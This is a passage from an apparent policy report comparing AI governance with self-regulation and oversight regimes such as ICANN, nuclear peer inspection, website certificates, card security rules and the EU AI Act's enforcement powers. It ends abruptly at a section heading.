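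The explanation is plausible, since losing accreditation would end a registrar's main business and fixing a fault is usually cheap. But outsiders can't check it, because ICANN names firms only at the formal stage. The firms it does terminate are often already defunct. In April 2026 ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) listed eleven terminations, mainly over unpaid fees. Kevin Murphy, who runs the trade blog Domain Incite, found in *"Bulletproof" registrar takes a bullet to the head* (2026) that none of the eleven seemed to have any names left. Trustname had fewer than 1,500. Whether ICANN would terminate a registrar with tens of millions of names remains untested. The same doubt would apply to an AI developer with a billion users. Suspension is the more credible threat there, because a regulator could bar new models while existing ones kept running.

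ICANN also audits firms without waiting for complaints. Its latest registry audit, completed in October 2025, covered 21 top-level domains. With help from the accounting firm KPMG, its staff reviewed more than 1,800 documents. By the end of the audit, twelve of the domains had fixed any problems the auditors found. The other nine had to submit dated plans for fixing what remained, and seven had finished by February 2026. ICANN publishes the findings and the names of those audited. It also chooses the outside firm and sets the questions, whereas each developer does both under the White House Accord.

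### Who can overrule ICANN

In 1998 ICANN signed a memorandum of understanding with the US Commerce Department that was supposed to hand over management of domain names within about two years. But the department kept the right to approve changes to the root zone until 2016, through later agreements and a separate contract. Its power to give that contract to someone else was the main outside check on ICANN. Other governments resented US control, particularly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

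The US Department of Commerce announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016. ICANN's new bylaws let its participants, acting through their representative groups, reject budgets and remove directors. They also strengthened the Independent Review Process, in which a party harmed by ICANN can ask outside arbitrators to rule on whether ICANN broke its bylaws.

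The best-known review concerned the .web domain ending. In 2016 Nu Dot Co won the auction for it with $135 million that secretly came from Verisign, which runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, began a review in 2018, and in May 2021 three arbitrators ruled unanimously against ICANN. Domain Name Wire's *Panel faults ICANN and tells it to make a decision on web* (2021) explains that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide on the Verisign deal. The panel left that decision to ICANN, which also received a large legal bill, according to Domain Incite's *.web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem*.

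After the ruling became final at the end of 2021, ICANN's board took another 16 months to decide to let Verisign's arrangement stand. Afilias's successor started a second review, then apparently withdrew it. Domain Incite reads Verisign's statement as a strong hint that the company paid for the withdrawal. The review process did establish that ICANN had broken its own rules, which no outsider can formally establish about an AI company's safety policy. But it took about three years to reach a ruling, which would be far too slow for AI.

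California's attorney general acted much faster over .org. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for more than $1.1 billion. Many charities that use .org addresses feared higher prices. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to the sale. In January 2020 the attorney general's office asked ICANN for information, and ICANN (2020) acknowledged that the office regulates it as a California charity.

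On 15 April, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the transfer in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020). ICANN had planned to decide that week. Domain Name Wire reports that ICANN dropped the item from the agenda and agreed to a new deadline of 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent, citing the change to a for-profit owner and the $360 million of debt the registry would carry.

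The timing suggests that the letter influenced the board's vote, though nobody can know how the board would have voted without it. The outcome is reassuring for people who worry that private regulators answer to nobody, but less so for .org users in Kenya or Brazil, who cannot vote for California's attorney general. The founders of a nonprofit to oversee AI would also be choosing which officials could intervene when they decided where to incorporate it.

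### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a better test than ICANN of what a multistakeholder body can achieve when its members are free to leave, because companies that need domain names cannot easily avoid ICANN. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded GNI in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after public anger over the companies' dealings with Chinese censors and police. Members promise to protect privacy and free expression when governments demand user data or the removal of content.

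Every few years each company undergoes an independent assessment, for which it picks and pays a GNI-accredited assessor. The assessor reads internal policies, interviews staff, and examines how the company handled a selection of real government demands. The company may withhold trade secrets, legally privileged material and anything the law forbids it to disclose. The assessor reports to GNI's board, where companies hold half the seats, and the board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort that improves over time. The public gets only a summary and the board's verdict.

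The board can place a company that fails its assessment under special review and eventually expel it. There seems to be no public case of an expulsion for this reason. Expulsion would hurt a company's reputation, but the company would not lose any customers or servers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2013, after the Snowden disclosures. It argued that secrecy orders could prevent member companies from telling GNI what the US government had forced them to do, so even an independent audit might miss it. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016, complaining that GNI had no clear standards for evaluating companies.

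Events later in 2016 supported the first objection. GNI's board found Yahoo compliant in July, but in October Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly searched all its users' incoming email for American intelligence in 2015. Yahoo called the article misleading. An AI assessor would face the same obstacle if a developer's most dangerous work were classified. The assessor should at least state which areas it could not examine, as METR did in its report on OpenAI.

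The Global Network Initiative's method would improve on most AI oversight arrangements because its assessors examine real decisions as well as policies. An AI assessor could pick ten model releases and ask for the internal messages, test results and objections behind each. These records would reveal much more than a published safety framework does.

### Three bodies for AI

In its Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, the G7 asked developers of advanced AI to take eleven kinds of action, such as testing for risks and securing model weights. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, filed the first reports that April.

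A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when an answer changes. But filing is voluntary, the OECD does not carry out inspections or verify answers, and the framework has no penalty for false ones, so a company risks little more by filing an evasive report than an honest one. The OECD could make the reports more useful by using GNI's assessors and publishing which answers an outsider had checked.

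The Partnership on AI has even less power over its members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its members now include more than a hundred companies, universities and civil society groups. It publishes guidance, including a 2023 guide to releasing large models safely. The closest it comes to disclosure is a framework on AI-generated media, whose supporters write case studies on how they applied it. It has no inspectors and no penalty for ignoring its advice. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it saw little sign that the partnership was changing how its corporate members behaved.

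In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue gathers governments and other participants, much as the IGF does, and the resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The experts assess existing research on non-military uses of AI and may not prescribe policy. They cannot order a company to give them data, and neither body can investigate or punish a breach.

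The panel could still help negotiators set thresholds. To agree on a compute limit or name a dangerous capability, they need an account of the evidence that both Washington and Beijing accept, and an American or Chinese company cannot supply it. American opposition to the panel makes it harder for the panel to provide such an account. The Dialogue has the same strengths and weaknesses as the IGF, and governments that want enforcement will have to find it elsewhere.

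### What could play the part of the domain name system

None of the AI bodies controls anything that a developer needs. Three resources come closest to the root zone.

| Resource | Who controls it | Effect of withholding it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and other designers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and governments through export controls | Delays or prevents the next large training run | Chips already delivered keep working |
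| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Can stop training and use almost at once | Some developers own their data centres |
| App distribution | Apple and Google | Removes an app from most phones | The company can still use the web, sell to businesses and run models internally |

Cloud computing fits ICANN's method best, because customers need it continuously and a supplier can cut off one without affecting the rest. The large cloud companies could agree to sell more than a set amount of computing power only to developers accredited by an independent nonprofit. The accreditation contract could require audits, access to test records and prompt incident reports. A developer in breach would first lose the right to start large training runs, while its existing products stayed online. It could take the dispute to an arbitrator, and terminating the contract would be the last resort.

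The cloud companies are poorly placed to be neutral gatekeepers, though. Google trains frontier models itself, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An agreement among competitors to refuse customers could also violate competition law unless a statute allowed it. Private gatekeeping can work when the gatekeepers benefit from enforcing the rules, as browser makers do with website certificates, but the cloud companies would be restricting their own products or investments.

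Chips are harder for a developer to do without, but the seller can impose conditions only once, at the sale. Tracking devices or meters inside the chips could extend that control once the hardware is ready. App stores reach consumers quickly, but they have no control over the internal use of a dangerous model.

ICANN got its position through a contract with the US government, which controlled the root zone, rather than through market competition. The closest equivalent today would be a government that made accreditation by a similar body a condition of buying or exporting advanced chips. The United States could impose this on foreign buyers through export licences, but it would probably need a new law to cover American developers at home. China would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit as the judge of its companies.

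Other governments tolerated American control of the root zone for 18 years because leaving would have cut their citizens off from part of the internet. A country with enough chips of its own could leave an AI accreditation scheme without a similar loss, because its models would work just as well without anyone else's approval.

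## Industry consortia and standards bodies

ICANN can punish a registrar because the registrar cannot sell domain names without an ICANN contract. Most industry associations control nothing that their members need, and standards bodies rarely have power over the firms that adopt their standards. But private rules can carry penalties that would worry a large company when they are enforced by a business it cannot do without. Browser makers have pushed two big firms out of the market for website certificates, and card networks have charged companies millions of dollars after thefts of card numbers.

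### From a written standard to a penalty

Ignoring a technical standard starts to cost a firm something after four steps:

1. A standards body writes a text that states what a firm must do, clearly enough for an outsider to check.
2. An auditor or laboratory tests whether a particular firm or product conforms.
3. The auditor issues a certificate, which usually expires after a few years.
4. A buyer, an insurer or a gatekeeper refuses to deal with firms that have no certificate, or charges them more.

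The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes standards but leaves certification to independent firms, whose competence national accreditation bodies check. If a certified company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can withdraw its certificate, but ISO itself imposes no penalty. A car parts supplier might then lose its main contracts, but the withdrawal would have little effect on a firm whose customers never asked for the certificate.

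The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers who design internet protocols, does not enforce its standards either. It has less need to, because a mail server that departs from the email standards may be unable to exchange mail with other servers. Safety rules have no such built-in penalty, since a language model that skipped every test for dangerous capabilities works with customers' software as well as one that passed them. Somebody therefore has to take the fourth step deliberately.

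### Browsers and website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Any authority that browsers trust can vouch for almost any site, so one careless authority can put users of almost any site at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

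Certificate authorities and browser makers write the minimum rules for website certificates together in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry consortium. The forum does not punish anyone, but each browser maker decides which authorities its own product trusts. Visitors to a site with a certificate from any other authority see a full-page warning, so no bank or shop would pay for such a certificate.

Public records make breaches easier to find. Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can search. Each log reduces every certificate to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. An operator can prove that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one by showing only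 about 20 fingerprints. The operator cannot alter an old entry without changing the final fingerprint. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission.

That December, Symantec decided to stop following the forum's rules for one of its older root certificates, from which other certificates derive their trust. Sleevi (2015) announced in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* that Google was moving to distrust the root. An AI developer that drops one of its own safety commitments faces no comparable consequence.

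The larger case began on 19 January 2017, when a post on a public Mozilla mailing list drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates. An investigation found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a phased removal. From April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 nearly all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, instead of rebuilding it.

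Entrust, another well-known certificate authority, lost Chrome's trust after what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes as six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Google announced the decision on 27 June 2024 and applied it to certificates issued after 11 November. Chrome used timestamps from the public logs, so Entrust could not evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to move. Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

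Google imposed both penalties itself, and other browser makers took similar action. Google had good reason to be strict, since a false certificate harms Chrome's users and Google's own services, while browser makers earn little from lax authorities. But Google also runs a certificate authority, and a firm that loses Chrome's trust cannot appeal to an arbitrator, whereas a registrar can under ICANN's contract. Competitors, researchers and the accused firm can all read the incident reports that Google relies on, which is a partial safeguard.

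An AI version of the logs would be cheap to build. Before each release, a developer could submit the fingerprint of its full safety test report to a public log and show the report itself only to an auditor. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to confirm that the report existed before the release and that nobody had rewritten it since, though the log could not prove that the tests were good.

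### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear operator, including those that had done nothing wrong. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' predicament and credits self-regulation with a surprising transformation of nuclear safety.

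INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had about 20 people, including permanent staff, engineers on long loan from the industry and peers from other companies, and spent two weeks on site. The team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), all 22 organisations licensed to run or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States are members, and their chief executives sit on its board.

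The ratings are confidential because, INPO argues, plant staff speak frankly only if nobody will use their words against them in public. But members have instructed INPO to give its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the operators, and the results affect each member's premiums. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend its membership. INPO has also committed to making sure that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learns of any breach of federal rules that a member has failed to report.

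GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, confirms that INPO has no legal authority over the companies and works through peer pressure. The commission's inspectors read INPO's reports at the plants but may not take copies or base regulatory action on them. GAO found no evidence that the commission was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. Over two years, however, the commission issued about 180 safety notices and held back about 12 more because INPO had already warned the industry in private, so the public did not receive those warnings. GAO recommended publishing such notices regardless.

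### What peer pressure could not do at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned part of it. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board with a history of the institute's warnings. Austin, a senior executive of the company, later forwarded the letter to the regulator (Austin 1988).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
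| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| October 1986 | The rating rises to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The regulator orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO's rating falls back to 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate asks the company to show his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the regulator |

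INPO had identified weak supervision and poor accountability more than two years before the shutdown. The company's executives were defensive, drew up improvement programmes and changed little. INPO also did not learn how bad conditions were. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had placed on the shifts to improve the operators' conduct, reported what they saw to management and, when that failed, to the regulator. In the company's interviews after the shutdown, people described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews, and relented only when Pate insisted.

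Peer pressure alone had therefore failed for more than two years before a whistleblower and a government order stopped the reactors. INPO's contribution came after the shutdown. By the autumn of 1987 Philadelphia Electric had reorganised its nuclear division, and its chief executive asked INPO's visiting team why it was still reporting problems. Pate told the board that the corporate organisation was the problem and that moving the same managers to new jobs would not fix it. Both of the company's top executives left in 1988, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the regulator's staff proposed penalties against the company and the individual operators in July 1988.

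World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO has also persuaded companies to shut plants or delay restarting them. Confidentiality makes such cases hard for outsiders to count. Both INPO and the regulator failed to notice that acid had eaten almost through the steel reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered the damage in 2002.

American nuclear plants became far more reliable after 1979, but the government tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The regulator almost certainly helped. Rees called the regulator the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as quoted in a later study of the chemical industry.

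### Chemical companies without a gorilla

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker backing. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people, the American chemical makers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, membership required a commitment to more than 100 management practices. The codes called for steps such as continual waste reduction but set no numerical targets, and each member graded itself once a year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the late 1990s.

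King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories above a certain size must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 to 160 of those firms belonged to the programme, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

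Pounds of emissions are a poor measure of harm, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A plant improved if its score was better the next year.

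Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members, though emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Still, none of the models showed the promised improvement.

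The likely explanation is that any company could share the programme's good name by joining. Companies with bad records gain most from membership, and once they have joined, they have less reason to spend money on improvement. Economists call these problems adverse selection and moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for it. Jennifer Nash, who studied several such codes, observes that trade associations impose them mainly in industries that the public regards as unsafe or lacking self-control. Such an association can protect its members by improving the industry's image, even if pollution stays the same.

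### When outside certification arrived

The association responded to the criticism by requiring outside certification from 2005, but two studies found no clear overall benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

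King is more hopeful. His Tuck School of Business paper, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste. The findings could all be right, because an auditor who certifies a management system checks that a company has procedures, responsible staff and records. A plant can have all three and still emit as much as before.

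The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party checks. It does not compare its members with other companies, so readers cannot tell whether the programme caused the fall.

### Fines that travel through banks

The payment card industry has a harsher system. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain a common security standard for anyone who handles card numbers. The council writes the standard and trains the assessors, but the card networks enforce it separately. Most shops that accept Visa cards have a contract with their bank, not with Visa, and the bank has a contract with Visa. When a shop loses card data, Visa can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the shop.

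The sums can be large. After hackers broke into Genesco, an American shoe retailer, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13 million, which the banks collected from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to recover the money, arguing that Visa had no right to it. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor for shops, agreed in 2010 to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa over a theft of card data. A shop that refuses to pay can lose the ability to take cards, which few retailers would survive.

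Passing a security assessment did not prevent these thefts. Assessors had found Heartland compliant before hackers got in, and Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies only after the theft. Target, another retailer, passed its assessment weeks before thieves took about 40 million card numbers in late 2013. Assessors visit briefly and see a sample of a company's systems, while hackers need only one gap and have all year to find it. Annual audits of AI developers would have the same weakness.

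The card rules work partly because the networks can charge for a breach after it happens, when the failure is obvious. This suits stolen card numbers, since banks can replace the cards and calculate the loss, but it suits an AI disaster much less well because the damage might exceed what any company could pay.

### What the stronger schemes have in common

| Scheme | How others learn of a breach | Who imposes the cost | Can a firm do without approval? |
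|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Public logs and incident reports | Each browser maker | No |
| Nuclear operators | Peer inspections, whistleblowers and the regulator's own inspectors | The regulator, and the insurer through its prices | In law, but no operator has left |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Self-assessment, plus public emissions data | Nobody | Yes |
| Payment cards | Assessors' reports, and the thefts themselves | Card networks, through banks | Hardly |
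| Frontier Model Forum | Members' own reports | Nobody | Yes |

Self-regulation seems to work when someone other than the member can see a breach, an outsider who gains from strictness can penalize it heavily, and the member cannot go elsewhere. In the inequality *pS* > *G*, logs and inspections provide *p*, and the browser, insurer or regulator provides *S*. The history of Responsible Care after 2005 suggests that the standard must also measure the result people care about, since better auditing of procedures did not noticeably reduce emissions or accidents.

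Rees and King point to some circumstances that make this easier. There were few nuclear operators, and a disaster at one would have hurt them all. They also hardly competed, because electricity markets were regulated, so an engineer could explain a safer procedure to another utility without losing customers. These conditions are drawn from four well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they are a reasonable guide but may not always hold.

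### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance on topics such as testing for biological risks, and helped create a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

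Sharing warnings about safeguard failures could be quite valuable. If one company discovers a trick that defeats its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the same trick may well work on its rivals' models, and warning them takes little effort. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs a similar service for nuclear operators, analysing events at one plant and alerting the others.

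The forum meets some of the conditions. Its members are few, and they share a reputation to some extent. Google, Nvidia and xAI all signed the White House Accord after incidents involving other companies' models. But the forum sends no inspectors, publishes no ratings of its members and has announced no penalty for a member that keeps an incident to itself. It also does not seem to have published the text of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how firm the duty to share is. A company that left would lose some useful warnings and some goodwill, but it could keep running its models.

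Competition is the larger difficulty. A nuclear operator in 1985 gained nothing when a neighbouring utility had trouble, but an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's trouble. The developer therefore has a reason to hold back the most useful information, such as a new way to make a model both safer and more capable. The forum most resembles Responsible Care in its early years, though its members are fewer and more expert. It could become more like INPO by having engineers from one member inspect another's safeguards and send the ratings to an insurer. The engineers would see secrets useful to their own employers, which was much less of a concern for nuclear operators, so staff on long loan or independent experts would probably have to do most of the inspections.

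### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI auditors

The main certifiable standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It describes a management system in which a company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, checks its own performance and corrects faults. Certification normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that conduct the audits.

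Schellman issued the certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025. Schellman's chief executive has criticised the White House Accord for leaving auditors' qualifications undefined. Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google also have certificates.

A buyer can learn from a certificate of this kind that an accredited outsider found a working process for noticing and handling AI risks, within whatever part of the company the certificate covers. It does not mean that a model is safe. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and names no test that a model must pass, so two companies could hold the same certificate and tolerate very different risks. It certifies procedures rather than results, a weakness that probably also limited certified Responsible Care.

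Some newer bodies focus more on the models themselves. METR and similar groups test capabilities directly, but they depend on invitations and do not issue certificates. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants independent audits of frontier developers to become normal. It has proposed graded levels of assurance that would show how thorough each audit was. These levels would help outsiders compare the six audits due under the Accord.

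The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that appeared in 2025, comes closest to completing the four steps. It has written a standard for AI agents, has auditors test products against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. The insurer loses money if a certified product fails, so unlike an auditor on a fixed fee, it has a financial reason to want strict tests. The model seems promising for ordinary losses, such as those caused by a customer service agent that makes up a refund policy. But insurers price risk from past claims, and nobody has a claims record for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The largest developers could also go without the insurance unless a customer or law required it.

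Buyers could create the missing penalty for ignoring a standard sooner than insurers could. If a few large banks or governments refused to use any frontier model that had not been audited against a named standard, developers would have to take the audit seriously to avoid losing that revenue. The buyers would need to ask for tests of the model itself as well as ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers only the developer's management processes.

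### Why competitors cannot simply punish each other

Competition law is a large part of the reason the Frontier Model Forum doesn't agree to cut off any member that releases an unsafe model. An agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm is a classic example of the restraints of trade that the Sherman Act forbids. King and Lenox cite the same law as one reason the chemical makers' association had so little control over its members.

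Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and enforced the boycott with its own investigators and hearings. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, and held that it would not matter if the copying had been unlawful. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement among AI developers to delay their next models for safety would meet the same objection, since it would limit what the companies sell.

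Certification can also lead to lawsuits. In a 1961 case, a gas burner maker alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a seal of approval, using tests that were not objective and that its competitors influenced. It also alleged that gas companies would not supply customers who used burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. A small AI company could make similar complaints if it failed a test that Google and OpenAI had helped to write and cloud companies then turned it away.

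Courts generally tolerate joint standards if the process is open and the criteria are objective, and companies may exchange warnings about security flaws as long as they do not discuss prices or release dates. A company may also usually decide on its own whom to deal with. For example, certificate authorities and browser makers write their rules together, but Google decided alone to stop trusting Entrust. Visa and Mastercard likewise set their own charges under their own contracts. AI companies could copy this by agreeing on tests through an open body and leaving each cloud provider, insurer or customer to decide separately how to respond to a failed test. But each would be tempted to overlook the failures of its best customers.

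Stronger joint sanctions need permission from a government. Under a 1938 American law, an association of stockbrokers may inspect, fine and expel its own members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn its decisions. The Defense Production Act lets the president's officials approve voluntary agreements among competitors, as they did for medical supplies in 2020, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. A similar approval could cover a joint rule against supplying computing power to a developer that fails an agreed test. The companies would have to request approval, and officials would have to check that the rule did not mainly serve to keep out smaller rivals.

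## Laws that turn company promises into enforceable duties

Governments can punish AI developers directly, without the permission that developers need to punish one another. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, demand documents about them and fine their developers. California has a narrower law in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three jurisdictions attach legal duties to companies' safety frameworks. The European fines are large enough to deter some breaches, but the American ones are far too small to change a decision about releasing a model.

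### What signing the EU code gives a developer

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the European market. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

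Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to supply that detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

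The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. A provider can show that it meets them in three ways:

- It can follow the code.
- It can follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law then presumes that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duty.
- It can use some other adequate method and explain it to the Commission.

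Companies that sign the code get lighter supervision. The Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code and will give them "increased trust". Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, though refusing to sign carries no penalty in itself. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, points out that signing does not bring the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

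No harmonised standard for the safety of general-purpose models seems to exist yet. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late. So the code will probably remain the main route for some time. Developers have good reason to help write the eventual standard, because meeting it will protect them better than signing the code does now.

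The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the Act, not for breaking a promise in the code, though a broken promise would be strong evidence of a breach. A company that leaves the code is still bound by Article 55 unless it also leaves the European market. No such duty backed Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it.

### The Commission's powers

The Act arranges the Commission's powers so that it can start with questions and escalate.

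| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state the purpose and the deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | The information it already has must be insufficient, or it must be investigating systemic risk |
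| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It can demand measures against a risk only after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the EU's Court of Justice can change the fine |

The maximum fine is the same for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation as for breaking the safety rules, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's Board can act when inspectors cannot verify a state's account. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but that figure matches the one in a separate article on misleading national authorities.

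The Commission has no power to approve models before release. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes a right to demand evaluations before a model's regional release, but the legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, contains no such right. The evaluation power covers general-purpose models, which the Act defines to exclude models still in research and development. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

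Article 93 is the most direct way to turn a promise into law. If a provider under investigation offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. OpenAI could, for example, offer to run every cyber test with live monitoring and no internet access. That commitment would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risk, because an inspector could check each test against it.

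Outsiders can also start the process. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a majority of members agree. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, inspectors can visit an undeclared site only if one government accuses another.

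### The first information requests

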